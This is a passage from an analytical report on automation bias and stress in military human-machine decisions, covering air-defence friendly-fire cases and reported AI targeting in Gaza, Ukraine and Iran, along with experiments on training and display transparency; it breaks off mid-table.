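The investigation found that Aegis accurately tracked the aircraft as it climbed but did not identify it as civilian. This only partly supports the account in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, where Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one that was climbing.

People labelled the track, first as an assumed enemy and then as an F-14. The ship's radar operators could not tell how large the aircraft was. Its Mode III reply was consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft had used every mode and had sometimes followed airline routes. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable when the track appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. In his endorsement of the findings, printed in the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never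 advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". He added that the sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14.

The testimony describes busy people who believed their colleagues and did not look at a number, which is closer to Hockey's account of people dropping checks under heavy demands than to algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues present the case as harm from a bias against automation, but the system had not identified an airliner, so the crew did not overrule it on that point. The crew also believed a machine when they should not have, since the F-14 label began with the stray Mode II reply.

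Kahn and colleagues support their view of the Navy's attitude with the 1991 training manual. The Navy issued the manual three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what this crew had learned.

### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which responded by bombing a radar. Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

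The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed the system's performance. Its full report was classified, and SpaceNews based its account on a summary. There is therefore more public evidence about how the Army prepared its crews over the years than about what each crew saw in the last minute before firing.

Kahn and colleagues trace the crews' trust in Patriot partly to its reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War. By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default. According to the Board, the Army preferred this mode because it was faster. Critics also said that training relied on "rote drills" instead of teaching crews to exercise judgement. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of the resulting crew behaviour: "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

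In some of the incidents, though, requiring a human decision did not prevent the error. Kahn and colleagues note that Patriot was in semiautomatic mode in these cases and that a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

This is the usual example of automation bias in war, but the public evidence does not fully establish that the crews showed it. Under the definition used here, they must have been able to know better. SpaceNews reports that the Board also blamed poorly performing combat identification systems and the lack of any way to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. A crew whose only source of information was wrong may have had nothing to check it against. The Board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, but that role would have helped only if they had the time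 and evidence to use it.

The causes were not new in 2003. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly.

It is also unclear what stress contributed. Doctrine, training and a reputation for success were in place before the war, and they could have led even a calm crew to accept the system's classifications. Stress might have strengthened this tendency by making crews fall back on their drills. To find out whether it did, investigators would need to compare how the same crews handled wrong classifications in calm exercises and in combat.

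### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Gettysburg was responsible for air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group of ships, which was fighting Houthi forces from the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, it fired a missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. One missile hit its target, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second aircraft.

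Marine Corps Times gives much of the sequence in universal time, in which it was still the evening of 21 December:

| Time | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| Around 17:00 | | The carrier launched strikes on Houthi targets |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The data link between ships and aircraft was down | |
| During the Houthi response | | Commanders switched strike jets to defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain |
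| Before the engagement | Identification equipment was not working properly | Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed; two returning jets carried the tag "unknown" |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | | The ship fired two missiles, and someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit |
| For almost five minutes after the first report | | The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire |

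The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had been firing that night. A lawyer on the strike group's staff was among the first to notice friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a missile.

Several sources of information failed at around the same time. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information, and people on the cruiser either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

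The friend-or-foe system had failed repeatedly during the deployment. It sometimes displayed old information or did not match replies with the correct tracks. Several crew members told investigators about such faults, but the people on watch that night did not know the system wasn't working. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that the friend-or-foe system and the data link were working.

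An invented example shows how a crew can misjudge a track when its identification system fails. Suppose there are 100 tracks, of which 50 are friendly jets and 50 are missiles. If the system works, 49 of the jets reply and the missiles never do, so only one of the 51 silent tracks is friendly. A crew that fires on a silent track then has about a 2 percent chance of hitting a friendly jet. If the system has failed, all 100 tracks are silent and the chance is 50 percent. A silent track looks the same on the screen in both cases, so a crew could weigh the missing reply sensibly and still be badly wrong because it did not know whether the system was working.

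The crew probably depended more on its equipment because the ship had been separated from its group. The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group and took no part in planning the strikes. A crew that knew the plan and the air wing's habits would have had another reason to expect jets near the carrier at that hour. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues speaking up firmly enough to stop a mistake.

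The investigators did not accept the faulty equipment as an excuse. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy relieved him of command about a month after the incident.

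The evidence about reliance and stress is much vaguer. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* says investigators faulted crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, but this is the outlet's paraphrase. According to the investigation, as quoted by Task & Purpose, "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch's understanding of events. That phrase could cover fear, lack of sleep, overload or distraction.

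Investigators were more specific about fatigue in another accident on the same deployment. In May 2025, a jet fell into the sea when the cable meant to stop it on landing failed. The investigators found that tired sailors had cut corners on maintenance and quality checks. The sleepless students in the Berlin experiment had become more careful, but they worked for only one night, under observation. The sailors had been switching between day and night shifts during months of operations. They also had too few people and poor supervision, so fatigue may not have caused all the missed checks.

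### Neglect, deference and hidden faults

The three cases lead to different conclusions about reliance:

| | Vincennes | Patriot | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong with the machine's information | The altitude was right, but a stray reply appeared on a separate display | The system classified friendly aircraft as threats | Friendly jets did not appear as friendly |
| What the crew relied on | Colleagues' spoken reports | The system's classification | Equipment it believed was working |
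| What might have corrected the error | A glance at the altitude display | Better identification and data from other sensors | Knowledge of the faults, and warnings from the rest of the group |
| What investigators said about stress | It may have played a major role | Public accounts stress doctrine, training and design | Physiological and psychological factors may have contributed |

In these cases, trusting the right part of a system mattered more than the overall level of trust, so general advice to trust the machine more or less would not have helped all the crews. The officers on the Vincennes should have relied more on the altitude reading and less on the Mode II reply. The Patriot crews should have relied less on the classification, if they had any other evidence. The Gettysburg's crew needed to know the state of its equipment before deciding how far to rely on it.

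The experiments on single operators also don't show how crews weigh what people tell them. On both ships, someone said the right thing aloud, but it did not change what the crew believed in time. On the Vincennes, an officer suggested that the aircraft was commercial. In the Red Sea, the aircrew's warning and the calls to cease fire had no effect for several minutes. An operator working alone only has to decide whether to believe the machine, but a crew also has to decide which of its members to believe. A confident claim repeated several times can then outweigh both a correct display and a quieter colleague.

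Time pressure explains some of these failures better than others. The Vincennes's captain had under four minutes to decide while also fighting a surface battle, but his adviser would have needed only a moment to read the altitude. The most puzzling failure in the Gettysburg's group is that nobody ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes, even though people already suspected a mistake by then.

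### The limits of accident investigations

Mistakes look more obvious afterwards, when investigators know the outcome and most of the other details no longer matter. Investigators can pick out the officer who said "commercial" from everyone else who spoke that morning because they know he was right. The crew heard him while also keeping track of gunboats, a jammed gun, a military patrol aircraft and a helicopter that had come under fire.

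Official judgements also depend on the standard investigators use. Fogarty found that the Vincennes's captain had acted prudently, given the information he used and the time he had. According to TWZ, the Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against the "totality of information available" to him. By that standard, they might have judged the Vincennes's captain more harshly, because the correct altitude was available on his own ship. The opposite verdicts are therefore poor evidence that one crew used its equipment better than the other.

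Even people using the same investigation disagreed. Crist issued the captain's adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the information he passed on, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the secretary of defense agreed. All three belonged to the organisation whose conduct was being investigated. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* noted that some people doubted that every decision on the Vincennes had been prudent, and that a congressional committee planned its own inquiry.

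Testimony is weak evidence of what people perceived under stress. Several members of the Vincennes's crew remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, and one said he couldn't get the figure out of his mind. The airliner was at nearly 13,000 feet. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the 7,800-foot reading appears on the tapes 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling. At least one witness had probably remembered a real reading but placed it at the wrong moment. Without the tapes, investigators might have taken the witnesses' agreement as proof that the airliner was descending.

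Another difficulty is that investigators mostly study failures, and the same accident files could result whether or not time pressure makes errors more likely. Suppose crews handle 1,000 tracks in combat and fire wrongly on 10 of them, and investigators find severe time pressure in 9 of those cases. If crews were under such pressure for 900 of the 1,000 tracks, the error rate was 1 percent with or without it, so it made no difference. If they were under such pressure for only 500, the error rate was nine times higher with it, at 1.8 percent compared with 0.2 percent.

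To choose between these explanations, researchers need records of tracks that crews handled correctly, and these cases offer only fragments. The 150 radio challenges in the month before the Vincennes shootdown would be useful if someone had recorded how stressed the crews were and what they believed. The same is true of Patriot's nine apparent successes against missiles and the friendly aircraft that its crews tracked but didn't fire on. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet that night but held fire. An account of why would be especially valuable because the crew, the equipment and the battle were the same.

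Another American ship, the frigate Sides, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and is the closest thing to a comparison group. Two of its crew members concluded that the same aircraft was an ordinary passenger flight. Its captain saw an altitude of about 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat, based on its course, the lack of radar signals, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Another person in the frigate's control room recalled excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

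The Sides's crew reached the right answer, which shows that it was possible with the information available at the time. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, the aircraft was not flying straight at it, and the ship's captain did not have to decide whether to shoot. Lower stress may explain why the crew did better, but so may any of these other differences.

Secrecy makes all these problems worse. The public version of the Vincennes investigation leaves out most of the rules of engagement, so outsiders can't tell exactly when the captain was allowed or expected to fire. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions of the Gettysburg investigation. The blacked-out text may include the passages most relevant to trust and stress.

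## Reports from the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

There is much less evidence about the AI systems that armies have used in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran than about the air defence shootdowns, where investigators could compare people's memories with data tapes. Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officers, official statements and expert testimony. In these accounts, the software mainly helps staff choose targets, so the time pressure usually came from commanders who wanted more strikes rather than from an incoming missile.

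The accounts from these wars contain many figures on how fast armies decided and a few on how carefully their people checked, but no measurements of how much they trusted the software. Speed, checking and trust can change independently. An army can decide faster because software collects the evidence sooner, while its officers check that evidence as carefully as before. Officers can also skip checks on software they distrust, if their orders allow it.

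### Twenty seconds for each target

Lavender is an Israeli program that scores how likely people in Gaza are to belong to a militant group. The news site +972 Magazine revealed it in April 2024, in an article based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. According to a passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, the army at first let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One officer reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

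Fortune (2024) summarised the article, giving Lavender's reported accuracy as 90 percent and noting that the sources were unnamed and unverified. If that figure is right, about 100 of every 1,000 people on the list were wrongly included. Checking the target's sex would reveal the error for any women among those 100, but not for the men.

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected such claims in a reply to the *Guardian*. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, and require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. The reply gives no figures on how long officers took or how often they followed these rules.

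Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that both accounts describe software that brings together information about people. They differ mainly on how much human vetting came afterwards.

A later *Washington Post* investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, gives more detail. Three people told the *Post* that Lavender did estimate how likely someone was to be a militant, which contradicts the IDF's denial. A person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phone numbers and addresses, or appeared in Hamas files. The accounts of the checking differ widely:

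| Source | Time spent on a target | What the check involved |
|---|---|---|
| An officer who spoke to +972 | About 20 seconds | Whether the target was male |
| People who spoke to the *Post* | Three minutes to five hours | One piece of human-derived intelligence, where the rule had been two; at times only whether the target was male, or nothing |
| IDF | Not stated | An independent examination of each target |

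In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected its rules of engagement, meaning the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite Dwoskin (2024), *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which appears to be the same *Post* investigation.

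The investigation supports them only in part. If vetting took between three minutes and five hours, 20 seconds can't have been the norm for everyone. But one soldier told the *Post* that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person described times when the only check required was that the target was male, as +972's source did. The 20 seconds were also one officer's estimate of how long they usually took, so other officers could have taken hours.

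The number of names alone did not force soldiers to decide on each one in 20 seconds. At its peak, the system had generated 37,000 potential targets, according to a source in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Spending three minutes on each would take 1,850 hours, or a little over six hours for each of the target centre's roughly 300 soldiers. Spending five hours on each would have taken every soldier about 26 days without a break. These estimates are rough because not all 300 soldiers vetted people, they also had buildings to check, and a chance to strike might not last long.

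### Confidence levels and formulas

Kahn and colleagues' explanation is plausible because changing a rule can produce more errors even if officers check as carefully as before. In an invented example, 10,000 people score above a high cut-off, and 5 percent of them are not militants. Commanders then lower the cut-off, which adds another 10,000 people, 30 percent of whom are not militants. If officers catch half of the mistakes in both periods, they wrongly approve 250 people before the change and 1,750 after it, even though they trust the software no more than before.

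The *Post* reported that analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate one of Lavender's predictions before the war, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. An officer who approved a target on one piece was following the rule, whether or not he trusted the software. One person familiar with the process considered the lower requirement acceptable in wartime and objected only that people "sometimes cut all the work".

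Commanders also approved ways of estimating civilian harm that could mislead even a careful analyst. For a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, one unit estimated what share of an area's residents were still there by dividing the number of mobile phones connected to a nearby tower by the number of people thought to live in the area. If the result was 25 percent or less, a light turned green and the target could go to a commander. Suppose 400 of an area's 1,000 residents remain, but only 200 have a phone switched on. The formula gives 20 percent and a green light, although the true figure is 40 percent, and an analyst who rechecked the division would not find the error.

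Some senior officers could not have adjusted their reliance on AI. Former officials told the *Post* that intelligence reports to commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. An internal audit had found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer, but a commander who didn't know which findings came from that tool could not treat them more cautiously. A survey of the commanders' trust in AI would have been a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

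### Grief, anger and demands for more targets

Some officers linked their use of Lavender to Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. According to Arab News, one told the *Guardian* that everyone there had lost people that day. "The machine did it coldly," the officer said. "And that made it easier." Arab News presents this as a claim that the AI was more trustworthy than a human who might be emotional.

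This is the closest these accounts come to a statement of trust, but it could describe several things. Grief may have made officers doubt their own judgement, which in Gao and Lee's model would increase reliance without any change in trust. They may have believed that a machine without feelings made fewer mistakes. Or they may have felt less as if they had chosen whom to kill when they used the machine, in which case its accuracy had little to do with its appeal.

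The officers also described pressure from their superiors. Before the attack, several people discussed an individual target and a legal adviser approved it. Afterwards, superiors demanded more targets and told officers to bomb whatever they could, according to one source, who said, "They really shouted at us." Another officer described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and said the system saved a lot of time.

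Grief, anger, hurry and looser rules all began within weeks of each other. Laboratory studies suggest that anger would make officers more willing to take risks, but officers under orders to produce targets might behave the same way without being angry. Comparing officers who had lost someone with colleagues who had not might help separate these causes, but this is impossible within the unit if, as the officer said, everyone in it had lost people.

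### From hours to minutes in Ukraine

Ukraine uses programs called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and make recommendations, according to Kahn and colleagues. In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, cited Ukraine at the hearing as an example of AI cutting decision times from hours to minutes.

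That figure describes speed and leaves open how carefully people checked. In the following invented example, the same artillery staff takes 200 minutes to approve a target without software and 20 minutes with it:

| Step | Without software | With software, same checking | With software, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports | 150 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Matching them to a map | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
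| Checking the target | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total | 200 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

A witness who knew only the totals could truthfully say that AI had cut decisions from hours to minutes in both cases. Mysyshyn argued that people often end up in a situation like the one in the last column. She said that in many scenarios the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot and stop a wrong recommendation before it did harm.

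Mysyshyn spoke as a researcher rather than an operator, and she did not say in her testimony how often Ukrainian crews override their software. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer considers the danger exposed by the Minab school strike familiar in semi-autonomous warfare. That suggests similar problems in Ukraine, but a developer sees them from a different position than a crew under fire.

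A researcher judging reliance would need operators to describe particular decisions, including what the software recommended, what else they knew and what they did. One artillery officer might reject a target because a patrol had just reported friendly troops there, and another because the software had been wrong the day before. Both would count as overrides, but only the first officer would have evidence about the target itself.

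### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US Central Command, which ran the American operation, used Palantir's Maven Smart System. Kahn and colleagues write that before the war, a US Army corps using Maven had matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war with only 20 people, where the earlier cell needed more than 2,000 support staff. A staff that small also has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

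According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This figure is the average gap between strikes, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target. If 20 teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent almost half an hour on each decision. Planners had also begun choosing targets before the first day. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, provides better evidence about speed. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that staff in past conflicts had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes.

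On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Officials described a long series of missed chances to correct the record:

| Date | What happened |
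|---|---|
| By 2017 | Builders had separated the school from the base with walls and its own entrances |
| 2018 | Satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database |
| Before the war | Planners fed the site into Maven, still classified as a military facility, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day |
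| 28 February 2026 | The missiles struck, and no specialist in preventing civilian harm had reviewed the site |

The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company added functions after the strike to look for such flaws, and these have already caught some anomalies.

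If staff failed to question the site because Maven gave no warning, they made an error of omission. The case would resemble that of the Gettysburg, whose crew wrongly believed that the ship's identification equipment was working. But some people's general expectations of Maven don't show that those expectations led the staff who reviewed this site to skip a check.

Whether the reviewers could have caught the mistake depends on what information they had. The school had a website and was active on social media, so an online search might have identified it. An officer who consulted only the main database would have found the old classification but not the analyst's remarks. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* mentions a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is puzzling because images from 2018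 already showed the football pitch. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or someone may have looked at them without recognising a school.

### Did Maven choose the school?

The early press accounts did not show that Maven had nominated the school. A former senior defence official warned the *Washington Post* against assuming that it had, as Gupta noted in April, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. Bloomberg's September account describes the software as a step between the wrong record and the strike. It says the site "emerged" as a recommendation, which doesn't show that Maven picked out the school as a new target or how much of the choice was the software's. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also concludes that nothing reported so far proves that software chose the school on its own.

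Staff could have spent a whole day with the same database and still approved the site, because its classification had been wrong for years. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to check newer images or ask another analyst.

Officials blamed the hurry partly on the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Review by these teams was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

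A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The duty to verify applied whether or not US staff trusted Maven.

### Biased reviewers or permissive rules

Critics argue that human approval becomes a formality at such speeds. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Mysyshyn told the hearing. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, also argues that people may be unable to verify targets as fast as AI produces them. To support this, she says operators in Gaza spent only seconds on a target, which Kahn and colleagues dispute.

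The commission opened its hearing with the case of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader who came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. His decision shows what a person can notice in a few seconds, but he had no screen marking the men as hostile, so we can't tell from this case whether he would have overruled one.

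Others blame the people who give the orders and write the rules. Experts told +972 Magazine that the killing in Gaza resulted from concerted human decisions. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told the hearing that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within limits that people have set. He told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Former officials quoted in the same article said the systems had largely worked as programmed, but people might have been unable to keep up.

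Evidence from Gaza suggests that commanders became willing to accept more civilian deaths, a change that does not depend on how much anyone trusted software. A former legal adviser to the IDF told the *Post* that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put the ratio in the recent war at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The IDF says that its assessments follow the law of armed conflict.

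But rules can also result from too much trust in a machine. Commanders may have dropped the second piece of intelligence because they thought Lavender rarely made mistakes, or because they were willing to kill more people by mistake. Only in the first case did trust in the software produce the rule, but an officer who followed it would behave the same way in both. Two people told the *Post* that former commanders had worried about a "religious attitude toward AI" in the intelligence unit before the war, which makes the first explanation at least possible.

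### Records that could settle the dispute

The share of recommendations that people override would not be enough to answer the question because, like the agreement rates in the deadline experiments, it may not show how well people tell right advice from wrong. If 100 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong and officers reject 100, they may have caught every mistake, or only about 10 if they rejected targets at random.

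Review times have a similar weakness. An officer might approve a target in 20 seconds after a colleague has spent three hours on it, or leave a file open for an hour while doing something else. Investigators would need to match the time spent with the evidence on the officer's screen, the rule in force and what the target turned out to be. They could then look for different patterns:

| Suspected cause | Pattern in the records |
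|---|---|
| Automation bias among reviewers | Under the same rules and with the same evidence, reviewers miss more visible errors when the recommendation comes from software than when it comes from a person |
| Time pressure | Reviewers miss more errors on busy days, even when the rules and the quality of the intelligence stay the same |
| Rules of engagement | Wrong approvals rise when commanders relax a rule, including among reviewers who still take their time |
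| Stale intelligence | Errors cluster in old records, and longer reviews help only when people consult newer evidence |

Several of these patterns could appear together, as the officials' account of Minab suggests. The last step, finding out what each target was, would also be difficult. People may disagree about whether a man killed in a strike was a militant, and an army has less reason to investigate targets that its officers rejected.

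Outsiders currently have little chance of making these comparisons. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that Israel used AI more for speed than accuracy, but warns that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. Hehir reports that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in 2024 strikes in Iraq, said it could not determine whether it had used AI.

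At the September hearing, Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved. The Pentagon's inspector general had found in May that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended.

The Minab investigation may have produced some of the missing evidence. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the findings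 until after the midterms at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

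## Tests of training, interface design and procedure

Armed forces have changed their training, displays and procedures without waiting for conclusive records of what went wrong in past cases. A change that helps a calm crew may not help one under attack, because it may require time or attention that the crew doesn't have. Researchers have tested some of these changes under time limits, but seldom compared a short limit with a long one.

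### Training under stress

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Cannon-Bowers and Salas collected its work on training in a 1998 book. One method in the book is stress exposure training, which Driskell and Johnston describe in three stages. Trainees first learn how stress affects their bodies and judgement. They then practise coping techniques, such as controlled breathing. Finally, they practise the task while instructors gradually add noise or extra work, or shorten the deadlines.

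A crew that has coped with hard exercises may feel more able to meet a real attack and so find it less stressful. The effect on reliance is less clear. In Gao and Lee's model, a more confident crew would rely less on the machine, so it would avoid more of the machine's errors but also reject more of its correct advice. Practice also strengthens habits, so a crew that spends the last stage of training accepting every "hostile" label would probably learn to accept labels faster.

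There seems to be no direct evidence on whether stress exposure training improves reliance. The West Point cadets had a lower rate of automation bias, but that does not prove that their training was the cause. Researchers would need to compare trained and untrained crews, both calm and under stress, and score their responses to right and wrong advice separately. Lower anxiety or better overall scores would not be enough, since a crew could achieve both by copying software that is usually right.

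Military courses could supply better evidence because survival schools and mock captivity cause stress more reliably than laboratory tasks do. Researchers could give trainees on these courses a decision aid that is sometimes wrong, then compare those with and without stress exposure training.

### Practice with aids that fail

If software mislabels one track in 1,000, about 90 percent of crews will finish a drill of 100 tracks without seeing a mistake, so instructors have to plant errors. But a crew that has seen ten wrong labels in a drill may start to reject correct ones in combat. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling crews that the error rate is artificial, and by planting errors where the real system tends to fail, such as near a busy airport or during jamming. The crew then learns both that checking matters and when to do it.

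The evidence for such practice is indirect. The well-trained Berlin students caught many more wrong diagnoses than Clegg and colleagues' briefly trained participants. Photographers in the drone experiment who had been warned in training about the AI pilot's failures kept trusting it when it failed. Whether that is good depends on whether the AI still deserved their trust.

### Displays that show the system's reasoning

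A crew can check advice faster if the screen shows how the software reached it, which researchers call transparency. Two Australian experiments tested transparency with a task in which a software aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, and participants accepted its choice or picked the other. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The weights of these measures changed with each mission, and hazards such as thunderstorms could change the figures.

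In the later experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students had 25 seconds per mission and an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display, which showed how much weight the aid gave to each measure, and 100 with a fuller one. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each measure and how it had adjusted the figures for hazards. If the aid had not accounted for a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the graph.

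| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Seconds for a correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

(One of the paper's tables swaps the two figures for right advice, but its more detailed results and its text agree with the order here.)

With an aid that is right three times in four, these rates give an overall accuracy of 82.5 percent with the basic display and 86.5 percent with the fuller one. Nearly all of the gain came from students accepting good advice more often. When the students practiced without the aid, they chose correctly about 83 percent of the time and took about 14 seconds. With the basic display, the aid made them faster but no more accurate. The fuller display made them more accurate than they had been alone, but some of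 that improvement may have come from experience, because the practice came first.

Students rejected hardly any more of the aid's wrong advice, even though the fuller display made its mistakes visible. To notice a missing storm, they had to compare the graph with the map. Easterbrook's theory suggests that a frightened person would be even less likely to do this.

These figures also suggest that practice with failing aids has limited benefit. Each student received 50 wrong recommendations and learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, which is far better feedback than a crew gets in combat. They still failed to reject wrong advice more than a quarter of the time. That is an average over the whole experiment, so they may have done better towards the end.

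The earlier experiment, reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), examined whether transparency works equally well with more and less reliable software. The researchers assigned 193 people to an aid that was reliable either 65 or 90 percent of the time. Participants had 60 seconds to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate. The experiment compared a display that gave the aid's final scores with one that also showed how the aid had calculated them.

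The extra detail made decisions faster and more accurate and reduced workload. It also stopped people from rejecting more good advice when the aid was less reliable. But people using the more reliable aid still accepted its rare mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that they checked it less because it was usually right. The extra detail therefore helped least with accepting bad advice, which is the most serious error for a weapon like Patriot, whose crews had heard for years how well it worked.

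Neither experiment tested the effect of time pressure, because everyone in each experiment had the same time limit. The students with 25 seconds used less than half of it on average. Neither experiment deliberately put participants under stress. Haduong and Smith did vary the time limit, and their hurried participants judged advice less well even with explanations, though written explanations and highlighted words may be harder to use in a hurry than a graph. A display that saves a calm student one second may not help a crew that has ten seconds to decide.

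### Showing how sure the system is

Software can also give its confidence in each recommendation. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent, and the labels were accurate. The information made no overall difference to their accuracy. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted more of its advice, including more of the wrong advice:

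| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
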